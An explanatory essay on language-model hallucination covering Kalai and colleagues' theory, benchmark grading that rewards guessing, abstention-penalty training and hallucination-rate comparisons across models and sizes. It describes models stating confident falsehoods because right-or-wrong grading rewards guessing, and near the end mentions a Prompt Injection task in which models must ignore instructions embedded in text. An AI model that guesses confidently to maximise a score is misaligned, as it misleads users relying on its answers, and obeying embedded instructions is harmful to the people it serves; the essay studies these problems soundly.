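The pretraining argument compares a language model with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test made up of single statements. Half come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. The classifier has to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/|E| and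 otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model's output is false, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often statements the model rejects appear in its own output and how often they appear in the training text.

There are two ways for the model to fail the test. If it accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The model can also fail by rejecting true statements that the training text contains. If δ is zero, rejected statements make up the same share of the model's output as of the training text. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output in that share, since each has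 a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors.

Birthday questions illustrate the bound. Each question has 364 wrong dates, ignoring leap years, and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the people never appear in the training data, and the training text always gives a date. A model with no information about their birthdays spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every statement false, which is wrong for the true half of the test. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

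The same model could avoid every error by always replying "I don't know". All its output would then be a response absent from the training text, so δ would be 1 and the bound would drop below zero. Pretraining discourages this, because if the model put too much or too little total probability on the statements it accepts, rescaling those probabilities by one factor would improve its predictions. A well-trained model should therefore have a small δ. OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4 before post-training are consistent with this.

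Calibration in this theorem therefore means matching the training text. A model that declines to guess strangers' birthdays is badly calibrated in this sense, yet its stated confidence could be accurate. The title of Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, uses the word in the same sense. The theorem does not imply that teaching a model to state accurate confidence would make it hallucinate more.

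### Facts that appear once

Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed can show roughly how many birthdays a model will lack. The estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else. Then the next such statement has about a 20% chance of concerning someone entirely new. A calibrated model that faces questions in the same proportions should be wrong about 20% of the time. It may have memorised all 20 million birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others the data missed.

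Kalai and colleagues prove this for what they call arbitrary facts, where each answer is random and no answer helps to predict another. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where the singleton rate is the fraction of training examples whose question appears once with an answer, and *N* is the number of examples. In the birthday case, with δ at zero, this gives 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or 18%. With only a million examples the correction for sample size is much larger, and the bound falls to about 8%. They also show that some calibrated method would do no worse than about 20.1% on the larger set, so the estimate is nearly exact.

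The bound holds for any learning method, so making the model larger without adding data would not lower it. This limits the claim that more competent models will make fewer mistakes. Spelling follows patterns that a better model can learn, and country capitals appear in the data thousands of times, but a birthday that appears only in one obituary follows no such pattern. More data or a search tool might help.

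Better models do reduce other errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor representation, because models read tokens rather than letters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, gives a similar explanation for false scholarly references. Most publications are mentioned many times, so few should appear only once in the training data, but a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

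### The theory's assumptions

The theory assumes error-free training data, although real training text is full of errors. Lecture notes from MIT explain that this assumption shows that hallucinations would arise even from clean data, and that errors in the data should only add to them. As *Innovation* (2026) describes it, the original 2024 framework has no prompts and counts any statement outside the training distribution as a hallucination, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be counted as hallucinating whenever it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper adds prompts and separates valid statements from errors, whether or not the training text contains them. It still assumes that users' questions resemble the training questions. The paper calls this assumption unrealistic but suggests that errors would be more common where it fails.

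A more basic disagreement is over whether hallucination is inevitable, as several researchers and journalists have argued. Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for pretrained models. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, adds that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, but one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

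Abstaining makes a model less useful, though. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its data must either produce some invalid output or miss some of the range of valid output. The database system avoids hallucination but is useless for most purposes.

### Grading that rewards a guess

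Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *q* of being right, guessing earns *q* points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA. The older, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

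Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, accepts a software fix only if it passes a set of automated checks. An agent that stopped to ask what the user meant would score zero, the same as one that submitted a broken fix.

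Grades affect models because developers use them to choose data, training methods and which model to release. Grades can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training models to recognise what they do not know, found in its pilot study that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention, leaving a high rate of hallucination.

### A penalty that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

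Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score of an answer with probability *q* of being right is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the stated threshold.

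| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at *q* = 60% | At *q* = 80% | At *q* = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2, and the *Nature* version gives 3.) Giving *t* points for abstaining and none for an error produces the same incentive. The rule is equivalent to the inequality from the backup example. If an error costs *L* and asking costs *c*, acting is worthwhile when confidence exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. With the earlier $40 and $5, the threshold is 87.5% and the equivalent penalty is 7 points.

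Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that the benchmarks developers already compete on should adopt such penalties. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so only a perfect model can be best under all of them. A model that knows the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses.

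Some tests already partly address this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* counts unattempted questions separately from wrong answers, although others often quote only the accuracy figure. A more recent "net score" subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so on every question, answering raises a model's expected score only if it has a more than 50% chance of being right.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

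The *Nature* paper tested four leading models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which a model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree and abstains if they don't. They scored each version with and without the rules stated in the prompt. The shares of right and wrong answers below were calculated from the published scores by subtraction.

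| | Right / wrong, no rules stated | Same, with check | Net score, no rules stated | Net score, penalty of 1 stated | Same, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

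The check cut errors sharply but also lowered every model's accuracy somewhat, so a developer who cared about an accuracy leaderboard would have reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the scoring rules, the check improved every score. This included plain accuracy, for which the prompt told the models to guess and the check picked the better of two answers. Stating the rules also helped without the check. Grok 4's net score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt mentioned the penalty.

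Models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check scored below zero, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. Their answers therefore showed overconfidence without the models being asked how confident they were. Kalai and colleagues ran the models on default settings and did not equalise their costs, so the table doesn't reliably show which model is best. SimpleQA also contains unusually hard questions, and a penalty of 9 would lower scores less on a test where the models were usually right.

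### Penalising wrong answers in training

If models respond too weakly to a stated penalty, developers could train them with it. In one early attempt, Wu and colleagues put a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty, but the model's hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold. They attributed this to noise from training on many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk, so they trained separate models for different penalties.

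*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the usual training method rescales rewards. The method samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four answers in a group are wrong and four say "I don't know", which scores 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so wrong answers end up at −1 and abstentions at +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The penalty's size affects the results only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these were rare.

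The same division can make a model abstain too much. *KARL* reports that, early in training, the groups that most influence abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Training then strongly reinforces abstaining, whatever its reward, and the model may learn to abstain on everything before it finds many right answers. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", there is nothing to compare, so learning stops.

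He and colleagues removed the division and shrank the rewards at high thresholds as training went on, so that huge penalties would not outweigh everything else. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and trivia questions with thresholds from 0 to 0.9 in the prompt, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Out of every hundred questions, wrong answers fell from about 26 to 10 and right answers from about 55 to 41. Their reproduction of Wu and colleagues' method barely responded to the threshold.

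This is good evidence against the claim that one model cannot serve several thresholds, since even a 4-billion-parameter model managed it. But at a threshold of 0.9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and its answers were right 81% of the time. It adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough. Someone who chose that threshold because errors had serious consequences would have found about twice as many errors among the answers as expected.

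*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. This is one of the few signs that training models to abstain gets easier with scale. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies the idea to agents that search for information, giving a larger reward for abstaining on questions where the agent's estimated chance of success is low.

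### How far grading explains hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* experiment shows that stated rules would make a hallucination-reducing method look better on a leaderboard. It cannot show that developers would adopt the method, or that leaderboards caused the overconfidence. The training experiments give stronger evidence that rewards affect guessing, but they used rewards the researchers chose, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI's decision to release gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, suggests that developers sometimes resist the incentive.

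Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider penalties for wrong answers compatible with their own proposal to report calibration. Their proposal requires a confidence score for every answer, while penalties require only that the model answer or abstain. Both are hard to apply to long free-form writing. Kalai and colleagues' framework counts a biography as a single error if two of its forty sentences are false, and it doesn't account for hedges such as "I think it was in 1987".

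Outside tests, users rarely state how confident a model should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a wrong answer about a lift's weight limit does far more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. A model trained to follow a stated threshold still has to choose its own when the prompt is "free some space on the server". Kalai and colleagues also exclude errors that depend on context outside the prompt and response, such as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. The agent in the backup example could have faced both problems.

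## How often models state falsehoods, by size and generation

According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported that 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were false with reasoning enabled. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, gave the same model a hallucination rate of 81%. Both figures can be right because the two organisations used different questions and divided the errors by different totals.

### Why published rates disagree

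The denominator alone can change a model's error rate severalfold. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model got about 22% of the questions wrong. This wrong-answer share is the chance that a question from this set would produce a falsehood. The model gave a right or wrong answer to only about 90% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. This second figure matters more to someone who already has an answer. Of the 32% of questions the model did not get right, it answered about 69% wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, and it measures how a model behaves when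 it lacks the right answer.

News reports often give a rate without its denominator. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure than the 11% Artificial Analysis listed for the same Google model. Voss may have meant the model's wrong-answer share, which works out at a little under 5%, but rounding doesn't fully explain the difference between that and 4.2%, and readers cannot tell which rate the headline refers to.

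Testers of longer replies must also choose whether to count false claims or replies that contain at least one. The second rate can be higher because one reply can contain many claims. Aigazine reports that 1.1% of GPT-5's claims were false, but that 7.3% of its responses had at least one major error.

Rates also depend on whether the model may search the web. A test with search measures how well a model finds and reads sources, while a test without it measures what the model learned in training. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, argues that what a model learned in training still matters when it can search, because it has to know enough to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that has never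 heard of it might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and confidently answer about something else.

The questions also differed in difficulty. OpenAI designed its prompts to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and tested each one on models from many companies to make sure it was hard enough. A rate of 81% on such questions does not show how often GPT-5 misleads someone who asks for a recipe.

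Choosing questions this way can also distort comparisons between generations. If a tester drops the questions that today's models get right, some of the remaining questions will be ones those models missed by chance. Next year's models weren't used to select the questions, so they may score a few points higher without having learned anything more.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded those that were ambiguous or depended on the wording of one document. For example, it narrowed a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a 2020 Privy Council case, and it discarded a question about the last edit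 date of a Python documentation page.

Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second AI model grades each answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. The grader counts "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried.

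The net score, which the paper calls the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. Partial answers and abstentions count as zero, so a model that declined every question would score zero. That score would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when Jackson and colleagues published their results.

Anyone who knows two of the published figures can work out the others. If *N* is the net score and *h* is the hallucination rate as a fraction, then the percentage of all questions that the model got wrong is

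*h* × (100 − *N*) / (1 + *h*).

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gets about 4.6% of questions wrong (0.11 × 46 / 1.11) and about 59% right (4.6 + 54).

### The results of November 2025

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro, which appeared shortly afterwards, took first place. The table below gives the published shares of right answers and hallucination rates, along with two columns calculated from them.

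| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 88% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered equally many questions correctly, but GPT-5 got ten more wrong in every hundred because it abstained less. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly than either but had a higher net score, 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13, and its lead over Claude came entirely from answering more questions correctly. When it did not get a question right, it was as likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining as Google's previous models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

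Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues correctly describe it as more reliable than models of similar accuracy. They suggest using it with tools, since a model that can detect gaps in its knowledge can look things up when it needs to. But when Haiku did answer one of these questions, its answer was at least as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's, though a user who read only the hallucination rate could easily conclude the opposite. Haiku declined most of the questions it could not answer, but it could answer so few that its wrong answers still outnumbered its right ones.

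Models with high general ability did not reliably do well on AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well on Artificial Analysis' overall ability index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they gave wrong answers so often. Meta's much older Llama 3.1 405B did better on AA-Omniscience than several models that outperform it on most other tests.

### A year of newer models

Artificial Analysis used the same 6,000 questions until the autumn of 2026, so results up to then are comparable, although it had published 600 of the questions and developers could have trained on them. The best score rose from 13 to 44 by early September 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The highest accuracy rose from 53% to 67%. On these questions, leading models went from being wrong about as often as right to being right well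 over twice as often as wrong.

Most of that gain came from knowledge, at least in Anthropic's models. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its score to accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for safety reasons, and did so on 9% of these questions, so its score reflects both models. The Opus models show the same pattern. Opus 5 gained seven points over Opus 4.8 on the net score, as The Decoder reported, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

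The trade-off is clearest in Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The formula above puts its wrong answers at about 23.8% of all questions, up from about 22.0%. Right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so the net score did not change. A developer would see an improvement or a regression depending on whether they looked only at accuracy or only at the hallucination rate.

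Artificial Analysis then released version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. It also replaced the grader with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one. Fable 5.1 is an exception, as its net score rose from 43 to 46, so the new questions probably explain little of the differences below. The wrong-answer figures in the table are again calculated.

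| | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 1 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Knowledge and abstention changed separately, and abstention fell in one company's models and rose in the other's. Fable 5.1 gets nearly twice as many questions right as Claude 4.1 Opus did, but it abstains far less, so its wrong-answer share has fallen only from 31% to 22%. Carbon's knowledge is only slightly greater than Gemini 3 Pro's, though the new questions are harder. Its wrong-answer share has fallen from 41% to 5%, mostly because abstentions replaced wrong answers.

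The most likely cause is post-training. A model's number of parameters limits how much it can know, but the training experiments with penalties showed that a developer can make even a small model abstain much more by changing its rewards. The scores don't prove this, because Google has also changed the model's size and training data by unknown amounts. If post-training is the cause, Carbon's low error rate depends on a choice that Google could reverse in its next release. Anthropic's models show that a later generation can guess more often than an earlier one.

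In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 answers nine more correctly than Carbon and 17 more incorrectly. Carbon is therefore the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 9, which suits someone who wants an answer only at 90% confidence, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

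A model can abstain too often to be useful. Gemini 4 Argon, which came out about a month before Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Its net score was at most 46, and with so few errors that means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Carbon led on the net score, not the hallucination rate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described it as the model least likely to hallucinate. The leaderboard predates several releases, among them Gemini 4 Neon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so Carbon may no longer lead.

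Kalai and colleagues wanted the tests on which developers already compete to penalise wrong answers, and this has partly happened. Artificial Analysis' overall index, which developers cite when they launch a model, now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucination, measured as one minus the hallucination rate. This formula can slightly lower a model's score when it learns more and states no more falsehoods. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in every hundred where it used to abstain, its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 22 errors would then be out of 31 questions it did not get right, instead of 32, so its hallucination rate would rise by about two points, subtracting 0.11. The wrong-answer share does not have this flaw, because it would stay at 22%.

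### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish their own hallucination figures in system cards, the safety documents released with a new model. These figures are harder to compare than public benchmark scores because the developer chooses the questions, runs the test and often changes both between releases.

The best-known case is PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public figures. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for the older reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. o3 was also right more often than o1, on 59% of the questions against 47%, which complicates the common view that reasoning models were getting worse. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. The smaller o4-mini was right on 36%, which OpenAI attributed to small models knowing less.

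The accuracy and hallucination figures sum to less than 100% for each model, which suggests that both are shares of all questions. If so, the rates by Artificial Analysis' definition would be about 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini. On this reading, o3 knew more than o1 and was much less willing to abstain, as Fable 5.1 was compared with Fable 5. o4-mini was also much less willing to abstain than o1, but it knew less.

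For the GPT-5 series, OpenAI used thousands of prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI model with web access checked the replies. Aigazine gives these figures for the reasoning version of each model:

| | False claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rise at GPT-5.1 is small in absolute terms, but it means about a third more false claims than GPT-5 made, and it appears in both columns. GPT-5.2 more than reversed it. A new release can therefore be worse than the one it replaces even when rates generally decline over several generations, and a company that upgraded its agents as soon as GPT-5.1 came out would have had more false statements to deal with. All of these rates depend on the grading model, and the true rates may be higher because a grader that can search the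 web will catch a wrong date more easily than a subtle misreading of a contract.

The figures for GPT-6 Astra do not belong in this series. OpenAI's blog post announcing the model on 3 September 2026 gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.2. A different and harder test is a much more likely explanation for the higher rates than a sharp decline in truthfulness during 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its safety benchmarks that changes in datasets, graders and policies generally make scores from earlier cards unsuitable for direct comparison.

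The figures changed within a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that by 5:20 that afternoon the rates had dropped to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. By the following evening they were back at 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model and how it is run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. A few percentage points is as much as Astra's whole rate, so 2% and 4.2% are hard to tell apart. The improvement over Sol is in little doubt, because Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's or less in every copy.

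Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of test items. According to a footnote, the post's scores are the best at any level of reasoning effort, so a user on the default setting may see more errors.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic tested factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations" separately. Input hallucinations presumably concern the material a user provides, as when the user mentions a file but never attaches it. Such errors matter more for an agent than a factual error like a wrong birthday. The notes also report that Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

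That claim seems at odds with the independent results for Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that Anthropic released to the public. Fable 5 led on AA-Omniscience because it knew more, not because it guessed less. The claim and the results can both be true, because Mythos Preview and Fable 5 are different models, the tests are different, and a model that knows more will state fewer falsehoods even if it guesses as readily as before. But the hallucination rate is a more direct measure of whether Claude models have become better at recognising what they don't know, and it has been rising.

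### Which falsehoods shrink with size

Models with published sizes give clearer evidence about the effect of size than successive releases do. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the benchmark, larger models tended to know more, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate among the models of known size. A few days later, the company told The Decoder's readers that accuracy correlated strongly with size but hallucination rate did not. Llama 3.1 405B outscored larger versions of Kimi K2 because it abstained more, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with only 9 billion parameters, outscored much larger competitors.

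Very small models can have very low hallucination rates. In September 2026 the lowest rate on the original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small cannot know many expert facts, so it must have been unable to answer most of the questions and declined almost all of those. It is like the model in OpenAI's example that knows no Māori.

Different developers trained these models in different ways, so even here they differ in more than size. Studies that compare sizes within a family, or that separate kinds of error, give more specific results.

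A September 2026 study of code generation found that the hallucination rate on impossible requests fell from 84% to 32% as models got larger. But the rate was still 85% when the request involved an invented package (a code library that does not exist). OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, had the same overall rate of 46% despite the sixfold difference in size. Package errors are more worrying because, although an agent's attempt to install a nonexistent package usually just fails, an attacker who guesses the name in advance can publish malicious code under it.

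On PhantomBench, another hallucination test, the largest versions of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 did worse than smaller ones. Models in each family share most of their training recipe, so this is stronger evidence against a simple benefit from size than any comparison between companies. The result would be expected if larger models can draw on more material to produce a plausible answer but are no better at recognizing when not to answer.

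KGHaluBench separates errors about an entity, such as confusing one person or place with another, from errors about its details. As models improve, errors about entities fall far more than errors about details. The theory of facts that appear only once in the training data may explain the difference. Hundreds of documents may identify a man as a composer, while only one gives the year he moved to Leipzig. The remaining errors are also harder to notice, because a reply with the right composer but the wrong year looks well informed.

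HalluHard tests models in multi-turn conversations. More capable models do better on it, but errors rise as the conversation goes on, and extra reasoning effort does not reliably help. This rise matters for agents because each step of their long tasks builds on earlier ones, and a model may later treat a false detail it stated early on as established.

As models get larger, their false statements decline most reliably on things that many documents describe: well-known entities, common facts, and requests that general knowledge shows to be impossible. Errors about rare details decline much less, and a larger model can be as likely as a smaller one, or more likely, to accept something invented. Whether a model answers when it lacks the fact depends mainly on how its developer trained it, and over the past year developers have moved in opposite directions on this. The older backup in the opening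 example is the rarest kind of fact, since no document in any training set mentions it. A larger model would know more about backup software but would still have to check the folder.

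## Tasks on which larger models or longer reasoning do worse

The largest Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models did worse than smaller ones on PhantomBench, which is an example of inverse scaling. In U-shaped scaling, performance gets worse and then recovers as scale increases, while in inverted-U scaling it improves and then gets worse.

Inverse scaling, U-shaped scaling and ordinary improvement are easy to confuse when the tested models cover too narrow a range of sizes. Suppose models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters get 60%, 45%, 30% and 80% of a set of questions right. Researchers who tested only the three smallest would report inverse scaling, while those who tested only the two largest would report ordinary improvement. Testing all four would reveal the U shape, but not whether a still larger model would keep the gains.

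### Common misconceptions

The first well-known case was TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It consists of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, a question might ask what happens to people who often crack their knuckles, a habit many believe causes arthritis. In the original experiments, larger models were less likely than smaller ones to answer correctly.

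*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) attributes larger models' worse results on some tasks to imitation. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Larger models predict better, so they are more likely to have learned misconceptions that appear often in the training text. This source of falsehoods is separate from the one in Kalai and colleagues' theory, which concerns rarely mentioned facts such as birthdays and assumes that the training text contains no errors.

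Later work found that the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions can reverse. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier observations of U-shaped scaling on TruthfulQA. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which learning from human preferences reversed the tendency. High TruthfulQA scores from newer models are harder to interpret because the questions have been public for years and developers may have trained on them.

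### The Inverse Scaling Prize

To find more cases, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest with a prize pool of $250,000. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, an explanation of why it mattered, and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which helped rule out tasks that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3.

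They also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, because wrong answer keys alone can produce inverse scaling. If someone swapped the answers to a set of easy true-or-false questions, better models would score worse. The people agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, and 11 won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no first or second prizes. Many entries showed inverse scaling but did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

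The tested models ranged from 13 million parameters to 280 billion, the size of DeepMind's largest Gopher model. Most had only been pretrained. McKenzie and colleagues compared them by the amount of computation used in training, which depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of text, so a "larger" model in their results may also have been trained on more text.

### Four proposed causes

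In four of the winning tasks, the prompt conflicts with something the model has memorised. In Memo Trap, the model must end a version of the saying about absence and the heart with "heavy", but larger models more often choose "fonder". Redefine sets π to 462, and the model must give the first digit of π. In Resisting Correction, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. In Prompt Injection, it must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarves.

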